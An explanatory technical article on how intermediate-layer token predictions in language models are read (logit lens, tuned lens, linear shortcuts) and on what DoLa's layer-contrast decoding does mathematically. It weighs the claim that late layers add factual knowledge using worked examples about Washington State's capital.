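# What changes between a language model's early-layer and late-layer token predictions

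## How a layer's prediction is read, and the claim that late layers add facts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Almost all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar stages called layers. The output of the last layer becomes the prediction. LLaMA-7B, a much-studied model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and the largest model in its family has 80.

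Researchers can also extract a prediction from any earlier layer, as if the layers after it did not exist. These early predictions differ from the final ones, and researchers disagree about what the difference consists of. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) popularised the view that late layers add facts. In this account, early layers predict words that fit the sentence and late layers add what the model has learned about the world, so subtracting the early prediction from the late one should make that knowledge more prominent. But the difference has at least four other possible explanations, and under most of them the subtraction has little to do with facts.

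### From text to prediction

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in LLaMA-7B). A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, which in LLaMA-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

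Each layer makes two additions. Attention compares the vector at one position with the vectors at that position and at earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of what those positions hold. It is the only part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward part) works on one position at a time: it maps the vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number there, and maps the result back to the original size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

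$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(Attention and MLP in fact receive a rescaled copy of the vector, which the survey leaves out of its notation.) Written out over all $L$ layers, this gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

The final vector is thus the sum of the embedding and every layer's contribution, so "what the late layers add" literally means $h_L - h_\ell$ for some early layer $\ell$. This difference can include information retrieved many layers earlier, because a late attention module may merely copy to one position what an MLP retrieved at another.

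To predict the next token, the model takes the vector at the final position, the last token of the prompt. It applies a final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and then multiplies by a matrix called the unembedding, which turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

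Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above one makes the distribution more peaked without reordering the tokens, so a model can become more confident in the same prediction.

### The logit lens

Every layer's output has the same length as the last layer's, so nothing stops a researcher from applying the final normalisation and the unembedding early. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and called the technique the logit lens. In the notation of Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, it is

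$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^\ell) = W_U\,\big[\mathrm{Norm}_f(h^\ell)\big],$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and $\mathrm{Norm}_f$ the final normalisation. A softmax over these logits gives an early distribution $q_\ell$, which one can set beside the final distribution $q_L$ that the whole model outputs.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, describe $q_\ell$ as the model's prediction at that layer, assuming nothing more enters the residual stream. This assumption is false at every layer except the last, because later layers keep adding to the stream. Training also never required the unembedding to produce meaningful predictions from intermediate vectors. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, notes that a token ranked first at layer 10 may lose its place later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked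 token. Barez and colleagues add that the lens is correlational. It recovers information from the vector but doesn't show whether later layers use it. A refinement called the tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), applies a trained linear map with an offset before the unembedding at each layer, to translate early vectors into the format of late ones.

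### How DoLa works

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, changes how a model decodes but leaves its weights alone. Decoding is the step that turns token probabilities into text, and the simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. DoLa adapts contrastive decoding, in which Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran a large "expert" model beside a small "amateur" one and favoured tokens to which the expert gave a higher probability than the amateur did. DoLa uses an early layer of the same model as the amateur, so it does not need a second model.

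To choose candidate layers, Chuang and colleagues first divide the stack into two to four ranges, depending on the model's size, and then use held-out questions to pick the range for each task. For LLaMA-7B the ranges are layers 0 to 15 and layers 16 to 31, where layer 0 is the embedding, before any attention or MLP is applied. Only even-numbered layers are candidates. Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"* lists the candidates for each benchmark. They are the even layers from 16 to 30 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the even layers from 0 to 14 for the others, including the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The method contrasts these candidates with layer 32, the last layer.

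At each new token DoLa computes an early distribution at every candidate layer and picks the layer whose distribution lies farthest from the final one. The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $A = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{A(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{A(v)}.$$

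The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they have no token in common. Chuang and colleagues reason that a large divergence means the output still changes a lot after that layer, so the layers above it are more likely to contain knowledge that the layers below lack. The chosen layer may differ from one token to the next. A simpler variant, DoLa-static, uses one fixed layer for the whole text. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's attention to choose the layer instead.

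The method needs an early layer whose predictions are, in the words of Chuang and colleagues, "*plausible but less factual*", but choosing the layer with the largest divergence from the final layer doesn't guarantee this. It can select a layer whose predictions are gibberish, since gibberish is also far from the final layer's predictions.

With the early layer $M$ chosen, each token $v$ receives as its score the logarithm of its final probability minus the logarithm of its early probability. This is the layer contrast:

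$$F(v) = \log \frac{q_L(v)}{q_M(v)}.$$

DoLa chooses the next token from the distribution given by a softmax over the scores. In an invented example, a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. The final distribution gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.30, while the early one gave Seattle 0.45 and Olympia 0.03. Greedy decoding from the final distribution wrongly picks Seattle. The layer contrast is about 0.11 for Seattle and 2.30 for Olympia, and a softmax over these two scores gives Olympia roughly 90 per cent.

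Used alone, the contrast score would often select nonsense. An irrelevant token's probability may rise from one in a billion to one in a million between the two layers, giving it a contrast of 6.9, which is higher than either city's. DoLa therefore uses a plausibility cutoff from contrastive decoding, which keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. In the example the threshold is 0.05, which excludes the irrelevant token. The cutoff also protects tokens that are easy to predict. If a token has probability 0.98 at the early layer and 0.99 at the late layer, its contrast is close to zero, and almost any irrelevant token could outscore it. But no other token can reach the threshold, so the easy token is selected.

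DoLa also applies a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. Chuang and colleagues added it because DoLa was sometimes more prone than ordinary decoding to repeat earlier sentences, particularly in long chains of reasoning. The penalty doesn't involve layers, so the quality of DoLa's long texts may not come from the contrast between layers alone.

### The claim about facts

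Chuang and colleagues use the capital of Washington State as their example. In their figure, Seattle has a high probability at all layers, "presumably because it is a syntactically plausible answer", while the probability of Olympia rises towards the final layers. They explain the rise by saying that the higher layers inject more factual knowledge. On a poster about the method, they say more briefly that factual knowledge tends to sit in the higher layers.

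Syntax only partly explains this example, because Olympia is as syntactically plausible as Seattle. Both are names of cities in Washington, and both complete the sentence grammatically. Syntax can explain why Seattle outranks "quickly" in an early layer, but not why it outranks Olympia. Two obvious possible reasons are that people write "Seattle" more often overall and more often near the word "Washington".

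Chuang and colleagues also cite their own qualitative observation. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for the name and the year were still changing in the highest layers, while those for function words and words copied from the question had settled by the middle layers. They also cite three earlier findings. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found information about parts of speech in early layers and information about meaning in later ones. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) located neurons tied to particular facts in the topmost layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) showed that altering certain MLPs can edit a fact.

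This support is weaker than it may appear. The first two findings concern BERT, which fills in blanks using the text on both sides and does not write from left to right. The third concerns a model that predicts the next token, but the MLPs involved are in the middle layers, as Gupta and colleagues note when they cite it. All three findings share the idea that a model keeps facts in particular layers. Concluding that these are the last layers, and that the layer contrast picks up their contribution, requires a further step. Even so, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still uses this rationale, introducing DoLa with the findings of Dai and colleagues and of Meng and colleagues.

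The range of layers that counts as "late" also varies here. For most of the benchmarks, the candidate layers start with the embedding, layer 0. When DoLa selects that layer, the contrast covers everything the transformer does, so facts could enter at any depth and still count as the contribution of the higher layers.

### What else the difference could be

Taken strictly, the claim that late layers add facts has three testable consequences. The vectors below those layers should not yet contain the answer, so even a reader trained to extract it should fail to find Olympia in them. Disabling the late layers should make the model lose facts but leave its grammar mostly intact. The layer contrast should favour right answers over wrong answers of the same kind, Olympia over Spokane as well as Olympia over "the".

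The model may instead have retrieved the answer by the middle layers and use the late layers mainly to settle the form of the output. The next token may need to be "The", the letter B in a multiple-choice test, or the first fragment of "Olympia" in the alphabet of the question. If late layers mainly do this, a good method for reading a layer's prediction should find the answer in earlier layers, perhaps as a related word or in another language. Contrasting late layers with earlier ones should also favor tokens that suit the required format, even where no fact is at stake. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) applies DoLa to T5, an older family of Google models, to make them follow instructions more faithfully. This is a natural thing to try if late layers deal with form, but it would need a separate justification if they add facts.

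The change between layers may also be a rise in confidence. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the predictions of successive layers as moving from diffuse to sharp, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors, calls growth in the top token's lead "late-layer margin expansion." If late layers did nothing else, the order of the tokens would stay the same and the top early token would also have the largest contrast, so greedy decoding would produce the same text with or without DoLa. The expansion should also occur whether or not the answer is true. One test is whether the contrast provides any information beyond the entropy of each distribution, which measures how spread out it is. *TriLens* (2026) measures entropy layer by layer to detect false answers.

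Gupta and colleagues propose an explanation from word frequency. In the lowest layers, the model has done little attention and cannot yet use its stored knowledge, so its best guess is a word that is common everywhere, such as "the" or "of". Later layers replace these guesses with words that suit the context. If so, the contrast mostly lowers the scores of common words. It should then favour rare tokens in any kind of text, including recipes and fiction, and raise a rare wrong name as much as a rare right one. The contrast's preference for Olympia over Seattle fits this explanation as well as it fits the claim that late layers add facts.

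The remaining possibility is that the early vector holds much of what the final vector holds, but in a format that the unembedding cannot read. *PruneCD* (2025) criticises DoLa on these grounds, describing its early logits as flat and poorly aligned with the model's actual predictions. Chuang and colleagues anticipated this objection to DoLa. They argued that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vectors change gradually enough for the last layer's readout to work on earlier ones. Their printed formula applies that readout directly to the intermediate vector and shows no separate normalisation. Because softmax is sensitive to the scale of its inputs, this detail alone can determine how flat an early distribution looks. If misreading explains most of the gap between early and late predictions, a better lens should shrink it. Where the early distribution is nearly flat, subtracting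 it takes almost the same amount from every token and so leaves their relative scores almost unchanged.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A model might retrieve a fact in its middle layers, give it the right form near the top and raise its probability in the last few layers, while the logit lens gives inaccurate readings of the bottom third. The explanations are also hard to separate in the data. Names and dates carry facts, but they are also rare tokens, and the model's predictions for them are likely to stay uncertain longest. Nearly every explanation therefore predicts a large contrast between early and late layers on "Soyinka" or "1986". An experiment has to hold something fixed to tell the explanations apart. For instance, it might compare the right city with a wrong one that people mention equally often, or read the same early layer through two different lenses.

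## What subtracting one layer's prediction from another's does mathematically

Some of the layer contrast's content follows from its formula alone, regardless of what the model has learned. The formula also shows what the early layer's token distribution must look like for the subtraction to favor factually correct tokens.

### What the difference contains

Taking logarithms of the two softmaxes turns the contrast into a difference of logits plus a number $C$ that is the same for every token:

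$$F(v) = z_L(v) - z_M(v) + C.$$

The constant affects neither the ranking of the tokens nor the softmax over their scores, so only the logits matter.

Logits have a convenient property. LLaMA and most later models use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $s$ and multiplies each entry by a trained weight. If $w_v$ is the unembedding's row for token $v$ with those weights folded in, the final logit is $w_v \cdot h_L / s_L$. Since $h_L$ is a sum of everything the layers wrote, the logit is a sum too, and each component can be credited with its share. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this technique, direct logit attribution, as an extension of the logit lens to single components. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, state the split as an identity for the gap between two tokens' logits. They checked it on two models, Qwen3-4B and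 SmolLM3-3B, and the shares added up to the models' own output with an average error below 0.05 nats. (A nat is one unit on the logit scale.)

None of these papers carries the split over to the layer contrast, but it takes only a few lines of algebra. Let $u = h_L - h_M$ be everything that the layers after $M$ write, and let $s_M$ and $s_L$ be the sizes by which the normalisation divides the early and the final vector. Then

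$$z_L(v) - z_M(v) = \frac{w_v \cdot u}{s_L} - \left(1 - \frac{s_M}{s_L}\right) z_M(v).$$

The identity is exact for RMS normalisation without an output bias. (GPT-2's normalisation adds a trained offset, and one has to take that offset's fixed contribution out of $z_M(v)$ in the last term.)

The first term is the late layers' direct contribution. The last term is a copy of the early logits with a minus sign. It appears whenever the vector grows between the two layers, because the normalisation then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the early layers' contribution.

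This alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose Seattle leads Olympia by 2 nats at layer $M$, the late layers add nothing that separates the two cities, and the vector's size grows fourfold. Seattle's final lead is then 0.5 nats, so the layer contrast, 0.5 − 2, favours Olympia by 1.5 nats.

The direct contribution also can't be interpreted on its own. If the late layers only double the vector, the final logits equal the early ones and the contrast is zero, but the direct contribution is half of every logit. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution in video models, objects that the usual accounting gives credit to tokens that only rescale the stream, even though they change no logit. This credit depends on one part of the readout direction, which made up between 32 and 44 per cent of that direction in the study. Net figures can also hide large opposing effects. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism*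 (2026), the final layer adds 0.7 to the gap between two tokens' logits. Features for verifying and checking add 3.5 at that layer, but other features, such as those for "assume", cancel most of it.

A direct contribution also shows which component wrote last, which may not be the one that computed the answer. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B sentences labelled with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" and had it label a new one. The labels mean nothing outside the prompt, so the model cannot have stored the answer during training. The right label led by 0.68 nats on average, and attention in the last six of the 36 layers wrote 0.66 nats of that lead. Yet when they replaced the outputs of just twenty attention heads in earlier layers with those from a prompt with the opposite answer, this carried over about sixty per cent of the change in the answer. So the direct contribution can come almost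 entirely from the last layers even when the task uses no stored fact.

*IG-Lens* (2026) points out that contributions which add up in logits do not add up in probabilities, because the softmax is strongly nonlinear. For example, raising only one token's logit by 1 increases that token's probability to 0.73 if it started at 0.50, but only to 0.027 if it started at 0.010.

### Three simple early distributions

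For any two tokens $A$ and $B$, the contrast ranks $A$ above $B$ exactly when

$$\frac{q_L(A)}{q_L(B)} > \frac{q_M(A)}{q_M(B)}.$$

Everything therefore depends on the ratios in the early distribution. Three extreme cases are easy to work out.

If the early distribution is uniform, the softmax over the contrast returns the final distribution unchanged. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) notes the equivalent for a pair of models, where a uniform amateur leaves only the expert's log-probabilities. In its summarisation experiments, using a uniform amateur scored higher than using a real small model. Llama 3.1's early distribution is close to uniform, since *PruneCD* measured its average entropy at 11.75 nats, against a maximum of about 11.76.

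The early logits may instead be a scaled-down copy of the final ones, $z_M = c\,z_L$ with $c$ between 0 and 1, as they would be if only the model's confidence rose between the two layers. The contrast is then $(1-c)\,z_L$, which gives the final distribution at a higher temperature. Temperature is the number by which a decoder divides all logits, and a higher one makes sampling more random. With $c = 0.5$, for example, the temperature is 2. Subtracting a less confident copy of a prediction therefore makes the result less confident. If the early layer were more confident than the final one, with $c$ above 1, the subtraction would reverse the token ranking.

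O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid this side effect by giving the stronger model extra weight. Their score is $(1+\beta)\,z_{\text{expert}} - \beta\,z_{\text{amateur}}$. The factor $\beta$, which DoLa lacks, sets the strength of the contrast more or less independently of the output's scale.

The third possibility is an early distribution that equals general word frequency, $q_M(v) = f(v)$. The contrast becomes

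$$F(v) = \log \frac{q_L(v)}{f(v)},$$

which measures how much more likely a word is here than in text at large. Information theorists call this quantity pointwise mutual information. Between two words with the same final probability, the one that is ten times rarer scores 2.3 nats higher. Li and colleagues derive a close relative of this. If expert and amateur are the same model and the amateur sees only the end of the text, contrastive decoding becomes an older mutual-information method that dialogue systems use to avoid bland replies. Layer 0 of a transformer is in a similar position. Its vector at the final position is just the embedding of the last token, so nothing else in the prompt can affect the early distribution there.

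### Ranking by change alone

DoLa subtracts the early logits at full weight, and the consequences are easiest to see by letting the weight vary. For a weight $a$,

$$z_L - a\,z_M = (1-a)\,z_L + a\,(z_L - z_M).$$

The score combines a token's level with its change since layer $M$. At $a = 1$ the level drops out, so DoLa ranks the tokens that survive the plausibility cutoff by change alone, and a token's strength at layer $M$ does not raise its rank. O'Brien and Lewis's score is the expert's level plus $\beta$ times the change, but this can still give the change too much weight. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, LLaMA-65B scored 51.0 per cent without a contrast, 57.7 with $\beta = 0.25$ and 44.6 with $\beta = 1$.

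*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the same idea for models of different sizes. Suppose each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Then subtracting the smaller "amateur" model's logits from the larger model's, with a weight below one, gives the logits of a hypothetical, even larger model, up to temperature. As the weight approaches one, the hypothetical model's size goes to infinity. The same algebra works if depth replaces size and the logits follow a straight line from layer $M$ through the last layer and beyond, but this assumes that they would keep changing at the same rate through layers that don't exist.

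Chang and colleagues call the typical failure "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees, and both models give that answer a high probability. The larger model also gives some probability to "invertebrates", but the smaller one gives it very little. The contrast therefore ranks "invertebrates" first, although the clues call for something that can fly and many invertebrates cannot. This happens partly because "invertebrates" is a rare word in general, as in the frequency case.

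*EpiCoDe* (2025) treats each model's logits as an ideal model's logits plus an error. In its version of contrastive decoding, the ideal logits keep a weight of one. DoLa's plain subtraction cancels the ideal logits, leaving the final layer's error minus the early layer's error. If the final layer were perfect, DoLa would rank the tokens that pass its plausibility filter by how much the early layer underrated them. This works well only if the early layer underrates right answers more than it underrates other plausible answers.

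### Two questions about Washington

An invented example shows how hard these cases are to tell apart from outside. A model must name the capital of Washington State, with only four possible tokens. The final distribution gives the highest probability, by a narrow margin, to Seattle, the wrong answer. All four tokens pass the plausibility cutoff of 0.045. The "uninformed" early distribution comes from a layer that encodes the need for a city in Washington, or a word leading up to one, but not which city is the capital. The frequency distribution reflects only how common the four words are.

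| Token | Final | Contrast with uniform | Uninformed early | Contrast with it | Frequency early | Contrast with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.002 |
| Spokane | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The contrast with the uniform distribution changes nothing. The other two contrasts both pick Olympia with almost the same confidence, so the output alone doesn't show whether the late layers supplied a fact or the subtraction raised the score of a rare word.

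If the same model is asked for the state's largest city and its final distribution gives Seattle 0.60, Olympia 0.20, "the" 0.10 and Spokane 0.10, ordinary greedy decoding correctly picks Seattle. The frequency contrast gives Olympia 0.54, Spokane 0.27 and Seattle 0.18, so it wrongly picks Olympia.

The uninformed contrast also fails here if the early distribution is the same for both questions. Olympia's probability rises fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.20, while Seattle's rises only by half, from 0.40 to 0.60. The contrast ranks Olympia above Seattle because it measures only the relative increase, not how likely Seattle already was. With a fixed early distribution, the contrast can answer both questions correctly only if that distribution makes Seattle between 1.125 and 3 times as likely as Olympia, the two ratios in the final distributions. Seattle is 8 times as likely in the uninformed distribution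 and 9 times as likely in the frequency distribution. Subtracting the early prediction at full weight can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even if late layers do add facts.

The choice of questions therefore matters a great deal. On questions where the famous answer is wrong, a contrast with word frequency can do well without any knowledge of the subject. A fair test would pair these with questions where the famous answer is right. Contrasts between models slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary factual questions. In two tests of factual recall, O'Brien and Lewis's method lowered scores from 60.0 to 57.8 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 72.2 to 69.9 per cent on TriviaQA. They used a separate small model as the amateur, so this is not direct evidence about layers, but the score is calculated in a similar way.

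### Why the most divergent layer can be the wrong one

In the example of the state capital, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final distribution is 0.15 for the uninformed distribution and 0.37 for the frequency distribution. For a uniform distribution over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens it is 0.69, almost the maximum of $\log 2$, because nearly all the uniform distribution's probability lies on tokens to which the final distribution gives almost no probability. DoLa selects the layer with the largest divergence, so among layers with these three distributions it would choose the uniform one, and subtracting that has no effect. The uninformed distribution is the closest of the three to the "plausible but less factual" prediction DoLa needs, but it would rank last.

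An unreadable layer does more harm when its predicted distribution isn't flat, because the lens's errors are subtracted from the score at full weight. Suppose the lens misreads the early vector and gives Spokane a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.05. Spokane's probability then appears to rise a hundredfold, far more than Olympia's, and DoLa outputs Spokane as the capital. The divergence can't be used to tell this error from a fact that emerges in late layers, because both produce a large distance from the final distribution.

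The rule is meant to vary its choice of layer, but it can end up fixed on the lowest candidate. *PruneCD* found this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, where the rule chose layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the stack and layer 0 when they were the lower half. If a model's early predictions approach the final one steadily, the lowest candidate layer's prediction is always the furthest from it, so the rule always chooses that layer.

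Some evidence, however, suggests that the choice of early layer matters. When Chuang and colleagues picked the early layer at random, the method scored worse than ordinary decoding. If every candidate layer had produced a flat distribution, the choice would have made no difference, so at least some early layers in the original LLaMA models must have distributions that affect the result. Work that subtracts a weaker "amateur" model's predictions from an "expert" model's suggests that the amateur should be weak, but not too weak. With LLaMA-65B as the expert, O'Brien and Lewis found that a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur helped on GSM8K and a 7-billion-parameter one hurt. Li and colleagues tried an amateur that counts sequences of three words, and text quality dropped because the amateur made too many mistakes of its own to share the expert's. Picking the layer whose distribution is furthest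 from the final layer's can therefore select one that is too weak to help.

### What the plausibility cutoff does alone

Without the contrast, the one-tenth cutoff has no effect on greedy decoding, because the top token is always kept. Under sampling, the cutoff alone removes unlikely tokens and brings the output closer to that of greedy decoding.

This matters when researchers compare a contrastive method with plain sampling. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive decoding in models that answer questions about images, using POPE, a benchmark that tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there. The cutoff turned sampling into a mostly greedy search, which does much better on POPE, so much of the reported gain did not require a contrast. O'Brien and Lewis also found that the cutoff alone improved single samples on GSM8K. When they took a majority vote over many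 samples, the cutoff alone no longer helped, but the full contrast did.

Without the cutoff, however, the contrast produces text very unlike human writing. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, the generated text's similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 is best.

The cutoff also limits where the contrast can act. If the top token's final probability is above 10/11, or about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, and DoLa must choose the top token. Under greedy decoding, DoLa can therefore change the output only at positions where the top token's final probability is about 0.91 or lower. These positions often include names and dates, but also the first word of a sentence.

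The final layer has little influence on how the surviving tokens rank, because their final probabilities can differ by at most a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, while their early probabilities can differ by any amount. If the early probabilities differ by more than a factor of ten, they largely determine the order.

### Which case a real model is in

The three simple cases can be put into one formula. Any set of early logits can be written, up to a constant, as

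$$z_M(v) = c\,z_L(v) + d\,\log f(v) + r(v),$$

where $c$ measures how far the early layer already agrees with the final one, $d$ how far it follows word frequency, and $r$ is whatever remains. The layer contrast is then, again up to a constant,

$$F(v) = (1-c)\,z_L(v) - d\,\log f(v) - r(v).$$

With $c$, $d$ and $r$ all zero, the subtraction changes nothing. A $c$ between 0 and 1 changes only the temperature, and a positive $d$ favours rare words. The claim that the contrast brings out facts requires $r$ to be lower for the true answer than for false answers that are just as common and score just as high in the finished model.

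We cannot tell from the algebra whether that is true. $c$, $d$ and $r$ may differ between models, layers and tokens, and $r$ would include any error in reading the early vector, as well as anything the early layer really lacks.

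## Whether the early readout can be trusted

The logit lens treats the contribution of all later layers as zero. Nora Belrose and colleagues call zero a somewhat arbitrary value in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The later layers' contribution may include a vector that is nearly the same for every text, and the unembedding may rely on it. Without it, the lens can return nonsense even when an early layer's output already holds a good prediction.

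### Why an early vector may not suit the unembedding

An intermediate vector only has to be usable by the later layers, which each have their own weights. A model could therefore represent "the answer is Olympia" along one direction at layer 10 and a different direction at layer 30. The layers in between could convert the first direction into the second, but the unembedding would respond only to the direction used near the top.

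Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of drift in Pythia 12B, an open model built for research. For each layer, they computed how the entries of the vector vary together across texts, then compared these patterns between layers. The patterns were less alike in layers that were farther apart, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. Two outlier entries with very large variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the raw comparison. With those entries removed, the drift with depth was smooth.

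An outlier also makes the vector larger, so normalisation shrinks all the other entries. If one of LLaMA-7B's 4,096 entries were 200 and the rest about 1, normalisation would divide by about 3.3 instead of 1, and every ordinary entry would reach the unembedding at less than a third of its usual size. If the unembedding gives the huge entry no weight and a later layer cancels it, the predicted distribution sharpens even though the model has gained no new information about the answer.

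Another problem arises in models with tied embeddings, which use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into logits at the output. In these models, the logit lens at layer 0 takes the dot product of the last token's vector with every token's vector. A vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with others of similar length, so the lens roughly returns the input token. DoLa's subtraction at layer 0 would then mostly penalise repeating that token. LLaMA-7B uses two separate matrices, so its layer-0 readout has no built-in tendency to return the input token.

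The logit lens can echo the input token far above layer 0. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, it often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers. Both models use the same weights for embedding and unembedding, but the researchers did not test whether this was the cause. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, on a sample text, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. The blogger who invented the lens had tried to fix it for the GPT-Neo family by passing intermediate activations through the last layer before unembedding them, which helped only partly.

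### The tuned lens

Written out, the tuned lens is

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The offset $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers, and the square matrix $A_\ell$ maps the directions used at layer $\ell$ to those the unembedding uses. The model's own weights, including the unembedding, don't change. For LLaMA-7B, each matrix would have about 16.8 million entries.

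Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the final distribution to the lens's distribution $t_\ell$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_L \,\|\, t_\ell) = \sum_v q_L(v)\log\frac{q_L(v)}{t_\ell(v)},$$

which is zero when the two agree. Belrose and colleagues started every matrix at the identity, so that each tuned lens began as an ordinary logit lens, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own output and not the word that really came next, so training gives the lens no reason to learn things the model doesn't know.

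"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also measured how biased each lens was. It averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, at an early layer and at the final layer. An unbiased lens would give the same averages at both, however uncertain it was about any one sentence. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means it gave the tokens the model favours 16 to 32 times too little probability, averaged on a logarithmic scale. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens.

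This matters for DoLa because the error doesn't depend on the text. If the lens always gives a token a thirtieth of its proper probability, the layer contrast always raises that token's score by 3.4 nats. Correcting for bias also changes what early layers appear to predict, since their top-ranked words are common under one lens and rare under the other.

The tuned lens also predicted the next token better, with lower perplexity at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity is lower when a predictor gives the real text more probability. A matrix trained for one layer usually worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers, which is consistent with the format changing gradually. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

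A lens can match the model's output while relying on features that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens causally in Pythia 410M. They searched for the direction in the vector whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the vector's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18, the ranking of directions by influence on the lens closely matched the ranking by influence on the model (rank correlation 0.89). They found no direction that mattered much to the lens and little to the model.

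The other check tested whether changing the vector at a layer affects the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. It replaced the vector's content in the ten most influential directions at a layer of Pythia 160M with content from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the two outputs. The changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

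### Linear shortcuts

A second group published a similar idea in the same month. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used ordinary linear regression to predict the vector at a later layer from the vector at an earlier one. Their matrix $A$ minimises

$$\sum_s \lVert A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{L}^{(s)} \rVert^2$$

over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position taken from each. This differs from the tuned lens in its target, since the regression fits the final vector and pays no attention to the token probabilities.

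In the early layers of a 48-layer GPT-2, the regression's top token matched the full model's 28 to 45 per cent of the time and was among the model's ten most probable tokens 62 to 82 per cent of the time. Using the early vector unchanged, as the logit lens does, lowered top-token agreement by more than 20 percentage points up to layer 44. The gap was wider in BERT, which fills in blanks. There, the unchanged vector almost never led to the right token in the first ten layers.

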